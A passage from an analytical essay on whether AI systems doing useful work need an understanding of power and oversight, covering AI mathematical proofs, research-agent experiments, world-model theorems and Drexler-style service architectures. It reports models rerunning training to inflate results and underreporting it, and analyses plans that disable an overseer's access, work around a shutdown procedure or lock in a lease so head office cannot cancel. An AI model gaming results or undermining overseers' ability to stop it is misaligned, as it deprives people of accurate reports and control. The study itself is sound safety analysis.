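| Mathematician | Nobody's, once the proof is correct | Nothing for the proof itself, though a good deal for funding and posts |
| Surgeon | The patient's and the operating team's | Whether a nurse will speak up when something looks wrong |
| Engineer | Few people's for a design, many people's for a project | How clients, contractors and inspectors will respond |
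| Sales manager | Customers' and sales staff's | How both will respond to offers, targets and pressure |
| Chief executive | Staff's, rivals', investors', regulators' and the board's | All of these, including when the board would dismiss her |
| Campaign manager | Voters', donors', allies' and opponents' | What each wants and what would change their minds |

In occupations near the top of the table, people use their understanding of power mainly to get the opportunity to work. Someone else can secure the grant for them, and AI systems already prove hard theorems without having to secure their own funding. Engineering falls in between, because the job title covers both calculation and persuasion. Garfinkel also pointed out that individuals mostly don't carry out large engineering tasks alone. The International Space Station took a network of thousands of people with different skills, and few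 of them needed to know how the partner governments bargained.

A sales manager's job is mostly influencing customers and staff. The results on car sales and enterprising demands support the inference best here, but they show only that better understanding helps, not how much a machine would need. A campaign manager presumably depends on influence even more, but Blickle and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody had yet studied political skill in politics itself.

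A chief executive has to consider her own possible removal when she plans. Suppose she can rebuild a factory over five years, with losses in the first two, or make smaller improvements that pay off at once. If the board will lose patience after 18 months, the rebuilding plan will fail however good it is. To choose well, she has to predict what the board will do to her, which is close to Carlsmith's question about being switched off. An AI system in her position would have to make the same prediction, unless the board told it to show a profit by the second year. It could then choose the right plan without knowing the reason for the limit, but the board would have to revise the limit whenever its patience changed.

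## Mathematical proof and running a research programme

Research includes two quite different jobs. Someone trying to prove a conjecture works on a question that another person has already stated, and finishes when the proof is correct. Someone running a research programme must decide which questions are worth asking, find money and computing time, direct other people and persuade reviewers that the results matter. In 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but agents that had to plan a research project themselves mostly did poorly.

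### A conjecture from 1979

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

The conjecture is about the determinant and the permanent, two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a larger table, both calculations multiply together one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and do this for every possible choice. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half.

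A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 quintillion such products. Gil (2026) explains in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that the determinant has shortcuts, which need only a few thousand steps for a table of that size. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) notes that the best known way to compute the permanent by adding and multiplying takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. Valiant correctly conjectured that the permanent has no good shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

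Valiant had therefore posed the question, with exact definitions, 47 years earlier. An internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version. The journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, writes that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Earlier that month, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with major implications for how the prime numbers are distributed.

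In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann that a machine that found proofs quickly enough could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Valiant's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are yes-or-no questions. Gödel's remark doesn't cover deciding which questions to ask.

### What a proof checker responds to

The proof checker Lean accepts a step if and only if it follows from the rules. Flattery, threats and offers don't change the result, and neither does who submits the proof. Success therefore doesn't depend on how anyone responds to the system, so the argument that useful work brings strategic awareness doesn't apply.

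As 新智元 points out, people still have to judge whether the theorem written in Lean is the one they meant. If someone drops a condition or changes a definition, Lean may correctly verify a proof of something easier. This matters more for problems like Yang–Mills in physics, which asks for a quantum theory with a list of required properties, so it takes experts to tell whether a formal version has captured them. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI appointed physicists to examine the Lean version of its AI's solution, and that they affirmed it while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Knowing what such readers tend to overlook would help a system that wanted to pass off an easier theorem, but it is of no use to a system that has proved the right one.

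These proofs show what the task requires, but not that the systems lacked strategic awareness. The model that proved Valiant's conjecture is a version of Claude, and it has presumably read a great deal about companies, governments and the people who switch AI systems off. It may well be able to answer both of Carlsmith's test questions, though the answers would not have helped it with the proof.

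Narrow systems provide better evidence that valuable research doesn't always require such knowledge. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It learned from shapes measured in experiments, and nothing in that data describes people or institutions. DeepMind has published its predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, learned from code and mathematical text, then practised on millions of problems, using Lean to check its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean.

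Olympiad problems are far easier than Valiant's conjecture, so AlphaProof's results don't establish that a narrow system could have proved it. AlphaProof and AlphaFold also relied on people for all the work around the central task, such as deciding which proteins matter. General models are now taking over some of this work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold, and that they use the language models to read the literature, write and code.

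### Agents with a project of their own

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that nobody can check automatically. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

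The agents handled all the engineering, including fixing broken servers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned them too quickly. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "a huge leap".

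*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen a method that human researchers had recently developed for the same purpose. After adjusting for slower training and counting only legitimate improvements, Epoch found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

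Epoch also tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard.

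These results may not hold for long. The testing organisation METR finds in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Poor research or poor strategy?

Most of these failures look like poor research judgement. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented that result as a key finding about the models' abilities. Knowing more about funders, rivals or overseers would not have helped it notice the mistake.

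The agents' use of their budgets is closer to strategic awareness. One of Carlsmith's test questions is what would happen if the system had more computing power, and these agents left computing power unused. Both Opus agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their own reviewing tool kept rejecting their papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake, spending everything in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours with no money. The researchers suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly. A better model of what resources could do for their project would probably have improved the papers. Such a model is part of what Carlsmith means by awareness, but it would only need to cover money and time.

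The agents could also find out how reviewers would react. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it produced many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions, but in either case the agents needed to run a better experiment.

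The two models that Epoch asked to invent a method, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, may have understood their audience better than their research problem. Both reran nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look good by chance. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning shows that both knew the reruns would inflate their results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was intentional cheating. Kirgis and colleagues saw nothing comparable, and their agents dropped more marketable claims and reported negative results instead.

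None of these tests covers the parts of running a programme where strategic awareness would matter most, because the people who set them took care of those parts. This is how the work was divided in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues:

| Part of running a programme | Who took care of it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The authors of the original paper |
| Getting money and computing time | The researchers, who fixed the budgets in advance |
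| Designing and running experiments | The agent |
| Directing others | The agent, but its only staff were AI agents it had started itself |
| Finding willing reviewers | The researchers, who had arranged for the authors to grade the paper |
| Getting a later deadline | The researchers, who decided to add 24 hours |

The head of a real laboratory has to deal with people who make their own decisions. Funders may prefer another project, a good scientist may leave, and a rival may publish first. Anthropic's proof of Valiant's conjecture would still have been correct if OpenAI's had come out four hours earlier, but it would not have been first. Anyone deciding whether to publish now or spend another week improving the paper has to predict what the rival will do.

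### Does novel science require a general planner?

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024), Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue that the demands of large scientific projects, such as curing cancer, lead to dangerous AI systems. Nobody can tell a system which steps will cure cancer, so people have to specify the outcome and let the system find the steps. The obstacles are unpredictable, varied and often unlike anything in its training. Barnett and Gillen argue that a system that keeps getting past such obstacles will behave as though it chooses its actions to bring about the outcome. They think current methods are unlikely to produce a safe system of this kind, but they don't say that one is impossible.

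The ability they describe is close to what Carlsmith calls agentic planning. It leads to strategic awareness only if some of the obstacles are people or things that people control.

Their examples of such projects include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Manhattan Project. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic has since used AI to produce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's theorem in 30 hours, but Andrew Wiles had already found a proof in the 1990s. Valiant's conjecture is a better test because nobody knew how to prove it. It fits most of their description, since people could state the outcome but not the steps, and progress on the permanent had been stuck for more than forty years. The proof also had to overcome unusual obstacles. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus signs make no difference,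 so the permanent equals the determinant and the proof has to use another formula. But every obstacle in the proof was mathematical. A system can be very good at overcoming such obstacles without representing anybody's interests, much as AlphaGo plans well without representing anything outside the board.

Barnett and Gillen could reply that searching for a proof takes computing time, which people control. A goal-directed system might treat a limit on that time as one more obstacle. That is a real worry, but it doesn't show that the system needs to think about the limit to prove the theorem, since someone else can decide how much computing time to allow.

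The Manhattan Project supports their argument much better. In *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), General Leslie Groves recalled that in September 1942, as the project's new head, he brought Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, a letter to sign giving the project the highest priority rating for scarce materials. Nelson refused until Groves said he would have to tell the president that the project should be abandoned because Nelson wouldn't cooperate. Groves's plan depended on knowing what Nelson stood to lose, which knowledge of physics could not have replaced. But no one person needed both skills, because Groves could handle Nelson while others did the physics.

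A laboratory could keep that arrangement and leave people like Groves in charge of other people, but this would limit how much AI could speed up its work. Barnett and Gillen consider AI that speeds up research about 30 times. Suppose a laboratory spends 90 percent of its working time on the science and 10 percent on dealing with funders, staff and reviewers. If AI does the science 30 times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the work takes 0.9/30 + 0.1 = 0.13 of the original time, so the laboratory is only 7.7 times faster. Even if the science took no time at all, the laboratory would be only 10 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use to explain how bottlenecks could slow AI progress. The better AI gets at the science, the more a laboratory stands to gain by also letting it deal with funders,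 staff and reviewers.

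## What theorems about world models prove

A theorem could show what every competent system must contain, which case studies of single systems running a shop or a research project can't. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. This is the closest thing to a proof of the step in Carlsmith's argument from planning well to having a model.

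In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a similar claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that the regulator follows a fixed rule. That rule could be to do the same thing in every situation, so a heater that is always on would count as a model of the weather.

### Environments, goals and agents

The environment in the 2025 theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can take any of several actions in each. The transition probability *P* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For example, if a courier robot in a lobby presses the lift button, the probability that the lift comes by the next step might be 0.3. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees the current state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from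 any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal's depth, *n*, is its number of sub-goals, so the cleaning goal has a depth of 3. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault.

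The failure rate, δ (delta), compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 percent of the time. The theorem applies to any agent that meets this standard on every goal up to depth *n*, regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of all the transition probabilities, each accurate to within a known error. Others use the term more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) includes any learned representation of an environment that supports prediction or decisions, even if it leaves a lot out.

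### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose an observer wants to use the courier robot's behaviour to find out how often the lift comes. The observer gives the robot a goal that it meets if it turns left first and the lift then comes at most *k* times in ten tries, or if it turns right first and the lift then comes more than *k* times of the ten. The robot can't influence the lift, so its only real decision is which way to turn.

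| *k* | Chance that the lift comes at most *k* times | Chance that it comes more than *k* times | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best robot switches from right to left when *k* reaches 3. The observer subtracts one half from 3 and divides by the ten tries, which gives an estimated probability of 0.25, close to the true 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse alternative as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

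Ten tries require a goal of depth 21, because each try takes two sub-goals and the first move is one more. Repeating the procedure for every transition gives a complete model. Theorem 1 limits the error of each estimate to at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error at a depth of 101 is at most about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has the same maximum error at a depth of 1,001. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a great deal about its environment if it keeps up its success rate on long enough goals.

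### Rare events

For rare events, the permitted error can be larger than the probability. If *P* is 0.01, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.014. The table shows this for a perfect agent. Its last column gives the depth at which an agent that assumed the event never happens would first choose wrongly on goals like the lift goal.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 101 | Error as a share of the probability | Depth at which ignoring the event leads to a wrong choice |
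|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% | 139 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% | 1,387 |

At depth 101 there are only 50 tries, so an event with a 1 percent chance of occurring on each try has about a 60 percent chance of never occurring. An agent that bets on it never occurring is therefore making the better bet, whether or not it knows the event is possible. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents, or agents with limited horizons, may not have to learn some low-probability transitions.

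A shutdown could be such an event. The theorem is consistent with an agent that handles long tasks well but ignores a 1 percent chance that someone will turn it off. It does not imply that capable agents will be ignorant of shutdown. Other goals could expose the mistake sooner, and an agent may know far more than its choices on these goals reveal.

The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, since an agent that can never be restarted can't get from that state to any other. A related result suggests that even a temporary shutdown could be hard to study this way, because a system that is off has no actions to choose between. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) considers agents that choose the best action for every reward in a large class. When rewards depend on the next state, these choices determine the transition probabilities wherever the agent has at least two actions,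 but the probabilities can stay hidden where it has only one.

### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. The researchers then gave each agent either-or goals and estimated the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

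For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 with agents that had wandered for 500 steps and 0.034 with agents that had wandered for 10,000. With the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and greater depth made almost no further difference. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average.

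These agents planned with an explicit model they had built while exploring, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one, which is the more surprising implication of the theorem.

### Agents that care only about the next step

Theorem 2 is about agents that are perfect at immediate goals, which require reaching the target state with the next action. Such an agent's choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

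Suppose a robot wants to be in the garden at the next step and chooses the left door over the right one. The left door may open 90 percent of the time and the right one 10 percent, or the figures may be 2 percent and 1 percent, or they may be equal. The robot only has to know which door is at least as good as the other. The proof uses the case in which all actions have identical effects, because any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

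Theorem 2 establishes only that being good at immediate goals does not require a world model. A short-sighted agent may still have one. For example, a language model that chose each action for its immediate result could still have learned a great deal about the world from its training text. The theorem also does not settle what happens in practice under myopic training, in which an action is never rewarded for its later consequences.

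### Randomness and hidden information

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to both cases. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could achieve a rate of one half by tossing a coin between the two alternatives, which would reveal nothing. The bound on the error is also looser. For a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.11 when *P* is 0.5, and about 0.046 when *P* is 0.01.

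The extension to hidden information is weaker than it sounds. The proof's goals have no deadline, so an agent only has to make the right first move. Even if it can't tell where it is, it can wander at random until it returns to the lobby and presses the button again. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and every state looked the same, the best behaviour wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities. Businesses set deadlines and judge work by what they can observe, so this extension doesn't bring the theorem much closer to the goals they set.

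Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required a low average failure rate instead of a low failure rate on every goal, and treated the tests as bets. A bet on whether an event is more likely than not has the same best answer whether the probability is 60 or 90 percent, so it reveals very little. Offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and varying those odds, reveals the probability. An agent that can't see everything also has to remember any past events that change the best bet.

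The models that these theorems recover predict what will happen if the agent takes an action. This is the right kind of prediction for strategic awareness, since Carlsmith asks what would happen if the agent tried to prevent a shutdown. Nayebi shows that the models don't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a past occasion, but Carlsmith's test doesn't include questions of that kind.

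### The formal case for a narrow model

All these results depend on which goals the agent is good at, which can help someone who wants a useful system without strategic awareness. If a system is good only at bookkeeping goals, the results imply only that it knows about bookkeeping. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for one reward reveals only *n* log *m* bits about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while a full model of that environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

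Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that real agents will always be good at some things and bad at others. They prove that no imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state can keep its failure rate below a fixed level on goals of every length. Suppose an agent is 95 percent as likely as the best one to achieve some goal. If it has to achieve that goal 14 times in a row, it is less than half as likely to succeed as the best one, because 0.95 to the power of 14 is about 0.49. This result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which covers only goals of limited length.

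Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition probability. If an agent does well on these goals, its estimate of that probability must be close to the truth, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. With 50 tries and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.0098, compared with 0.07 under Theorem 1 when *P* is 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.1, the two limits are about 0.044 and 0.075. But even the tighter test can't be used to distinguish a 1 percent risk from no risk, because with 50 tries a perfect agent makes the same choices for any probability below about 2 percent.

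To decide which transitions to certify, the tester also needs to know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them. This is feasible in a simulator, but it would be much harder to estimate how likely a company's board is to react in a particular way to an AI system that hides a mistake.

An agent can be excellent at one long task while having a poor model of its surroundings, as an experiment in a 625-cell maze shows. Lu and colleagues put a key and a door in places where they had certified the agent's knowledge, and a pen and paper in places where certification had failed. The agent found the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. The researchers chose the places to produce this contrast, so the result doesn't show how often useful knowledge happens to be separable in this way.

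### Being right only about what matters

Another line of research concerns how engineers build models. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what helps it plan. Planning programs usually calculate a state's value by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow. Two models are value equivalent if this calculation gives the same results with either one, for a given set of policies and a given way of valuing states.

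Suppose a corridor leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and both are ten minutes from where the robot has to deliver a parcel. A model that always predicts the red room is wrong half the time, but it gives the correct delivery time. If the robot has to fetch something from the blue room, the same model predicts certain failure, although the true chance of failure is one half. As the set of policies and valuations grows, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only an accurate model is left.

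Grimm gives MuZero as an example of this principle. MuZero is a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari video games without being told the rules. It plans with a learned model that only has to predict rewards, the program's own likely moves and how well it will do. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the idea by showing that, as long as the reward stays the same, a model can ignore many aspects of the environment and still get the long-run value of every policy right, and so lead to the best possible behaviour.

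*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents that can carry out a general range of instructions must have partial world models, which cover the actions that serve those instructions. In tabletop robotics tasks, planning with partial models required searching fewer possibilities and earned higher rewards than planning with full models. Richens co-wrote the paper, which refines the original theorem.

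### When the overseer is part of the task

A narrow model still has to include whatever affects success, and that often includes overseers. Suppose a purchasing system has to complete 100 orders, and each order it places without the owner's approval carries a 1 percent chance that the owner will stop it. If it never asks, it finishes the job about 37 percent of the time. If asking removes the risk, a system that never asks has a failure rate of 0.63. The bound allowed the agent to overlook a 1 percent risk, but over 100 orders that risk makes most attempts fail. Value equivalence doesn't remove the need to model the owner, because a model that mispredicts the owner's reaction also mispredicts the value of placing an order.

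The system could still succeed with the rule "always ask", just as the bakery's purchasing program could rely on its table of past prices. The rule is no longer enough when owners differ, because a strict owner may stop a system that doesn't ask, while an impatient one may replace a system that asks about everything. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) analyses situations like this, where the agent has to infer from experience which environment it is in.

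Suppose the wrong choice loses 20 percent of the job's value with either owner. If the system's memory were the same in both cases, it would behave the same way with both and lose at least 10 percent with one of them. To lose less than 10 percent with both, it must remember something that distinguishes them. If it loses no more than 2 percent with either, what it remembers in the two cases can overlap by at most 20 percent. Nayebi proves a similar result for an average over many tasks. So a system that works well for many different owners has to represent at least part of how its overseer will react.

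But the system may not have to represent much. Yamin and colleagues require its memory to differ only if the two environments call for different actions. If both owners are happy with a system that asks about orders above $500, it never needs to tell them apart. Even when it does, it has to know which owner wants to be asked, not what would happen if it disabled the owner's access. It could wrongly believe that disabling access is impossible and still do the job equally well, as long as disabling access was never the best way to do it.

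If disabling access would help with the job, though, a system that performs as well as possible has to know that it would. The formal case for narrow models is therefore strongest when going against the overseer rarely helps, and it weakens as the overseer's restrictions hinder the job more. Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence also matter here, because if power is useful for fewer goals than people often assume, a system can be wrong about power and still do most jobs well.

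Developers can also count any interference with the overseer as a failure, however much reward it brings. A system that does well under that rule has to recognise and avoid interference, but none of these theorems implies that it must also predict what interference would achieve.

### From recoverable models to real planning

Real work may require a much narrower range of goals than the theorem assumes. The 20-state environment has 2,000 possible transitions, so with 50 either-or goals for each, the proof's procedure needs about 100,000 goals. These are also not goals a business would want achieved. To find out how often delaying an audit leads to a shutdown, the observer would need an agent that is good at repeatedly delaying the audit and ending up with a chosen number of shutdowns. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never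 test.

The simplest statement of Theorem 1 assumes that the agent is good at every goal up to a certain depth. In the real world, this would include keeping its own computer running or getting control of a bank account. An agent that was good at all such goals would have something close to strategic awareness, but the assumption already contains most of that conclusion. The useful question is whether being good at the goals customers pay for brings the same knowledge. Perhaps it does, since companies train general models on a very wide range of tasks, but none of these papers measures how wide that range is.

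Theorem 1 assumes that transition probabilities stay the same, but in open-ended work markets shift and owners change their minds. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved earlier that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging one. A system that kept a company profitable through a change of owner would therefore have to know more than Theorem 1 requires, though still only about the changes that affect its results.

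Carlsmith also requires a system to plan with its model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Someone could work out the Moon's cycle from a long enough tide table, even though the table is only a list of times and heights. For goals the agent already handles well, the difference hardly matters, because its choices are about as good as a planner's. It matters more in new situations, such as when an owner introduces a shutdown procedure the system has never met. A planner could work out how the procedure affects its job and how to get around it, while a system with only stored responses could do neither.

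## Dividing a large goal among systems that each see only a part

A company might try to get a planner's results without building any system that understands power. It could split a goal into tasks, give each task to a separate system, and show each system only what its task requires. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the best-known version of this idea.

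### A collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and none of these requires every skill. Drexler therefore expected general ability to come from a large collection of narrower systems, which he called comprehensive AI services. Together they could do any task, including building a new system for a task that none of them can do yet.

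He argued mainly that specialisation works. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and sales staff because people can learn each job without learning the others, and the manager who coordinates them needs only a little of what each one knows. If one system did all this work, the work would still be divided, but the divisions would be hidden.

Drexler accepted that each system could be knowledgeable. A translation system improves as it learns about history and people's motives, but it only turns one text into another. A system that translates political memoirs could understand power very well and never plan anything, so it would lack strategic awareness by Carlsmith's definition. Drexler's reply is therefore more about how systems use their knowledge than about whether they have it.

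Drexler has since proposed that plans should exist outside the systems, in a form people can read, and that every task should have a limit on time and money. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from systems that look for problems, specialised systems carry out the chosen plan, and others review the results. The systems might collude, but Drexler thinks that opposing roles, different training and limited communication would make this difficult. Different training may be the hardest of these to achieve, because developers now often build such arrangements from copies of one general model with different instructions.

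### Carlsmith's company of four systems

Carlsmith imagined automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. The first predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. The second generates plans with high predicted earnings. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth breaks the plan into sub-tasks for other systems.

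None of the four systems is trying to maximise the company's lawful earnings, but together they plan towards that goal. Their designers combined them for this purpose, and Carlsmith counts the combination as a strategically aware planner.

Drexler's position is closer to this than it first appears. He warned that broad understanding of the world could bring enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint. His proposal relies on people to choose the plans, but nobody does that in Carlsmith's company.

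### Launching a coffee grinder

Suppose a kitchenware company wants to launch a coffee grinder and gives each part of the job to a separate system.

| Sub-task | What it must know about rivals | What it must know about customers | What it must know about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing features | What their grinders offer | What buyers complain about | The cost of each feature |
| Buying parts | Nothing | Nothing | A price limit |
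| Setting the price | Their prices | How sales fall as the price rises | The cost of each grinder |
| Advertising | Their advertisements | What persuades them | The advertising allowance |
| Checking the law | The rules on competition | The rules on safety and refunds | Nothing |
| Comparing whole plans | How they would respond to each plan | How they would respond to each plan and to rivals | The total, and what head office might add or cut |

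The first five need only world models limited to the task at hand, but the last needs much more. A small calculation shows why the company can't leave it out.

Each grinder costs $50 to make and sells for $100. A rival is about to launch a similar one. The company will sell 6,000 grinders in the first year if the rival launches, for a profit of $300,000, and 10,000 if it doesn't, for a profit of $500,000. Both companies depend on the same factory for the grinding parts. For an extra $80,000, the factory will supply nobody else, which would delay the rival by a year and raise the company's first-year profit to $420,000.

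The purchasing system would turn this contract down because it considers only the extra $80,000 cost. A forecaster that compares whole plans would choose it, but only if it can predict that losing the factory would delay the rival. That prediction is a model of the company's leverage, and in this case the forecaster alone contains it.

A human manager, instead of an AI system, could keep track of the overall situation. She would understand what the factory means to the rival and tell the purchasing system to pay the extra $80,000, while every AI system stayed as narrow as before.

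The company could also split the forecaster's work between two systems. One would estimate how long the rival needs to find another factory, the other would estimate sales with and without a rival, and a spreadsheet would do the subtraction. Neither system would represent the fact that the company can shut a rival out, yet the company would sign the contract for that benefit. The overall model would be in the list of questions and the spreadsheet that combines the answers.

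A person or a system still has to think of asking how long the rival would need. If a person writes the question, the strategic idea is theirs. A system that comes up with it probably needs to know what rivals depend on and why that matters. The old list of questions may be enough for a tenth grinder much like the first nine, but a launch with unfamiliar obstacles needs new questions, and whatever produces them needs a broader understanding of the situation.

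The same arrangement can produce plans that work around its overseer. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that head office will cancel the launch, which would then earn nothing. The exclusive-contract plan is worth 0.7 × $420,000 = $294,000 on average. Adding a warehouse lease with no exit clause costs $20,000 but makes head office reluctant to cancel, which cuts the chance of cancellation to 10 percent. The plan is then worth 0.9 × $420,000 − $20,000 = $358,000. A forecaster that includes head office's reactions will favour the lease, even if no component wants the project to survive, and the legal checker may see nothing wrong with it.

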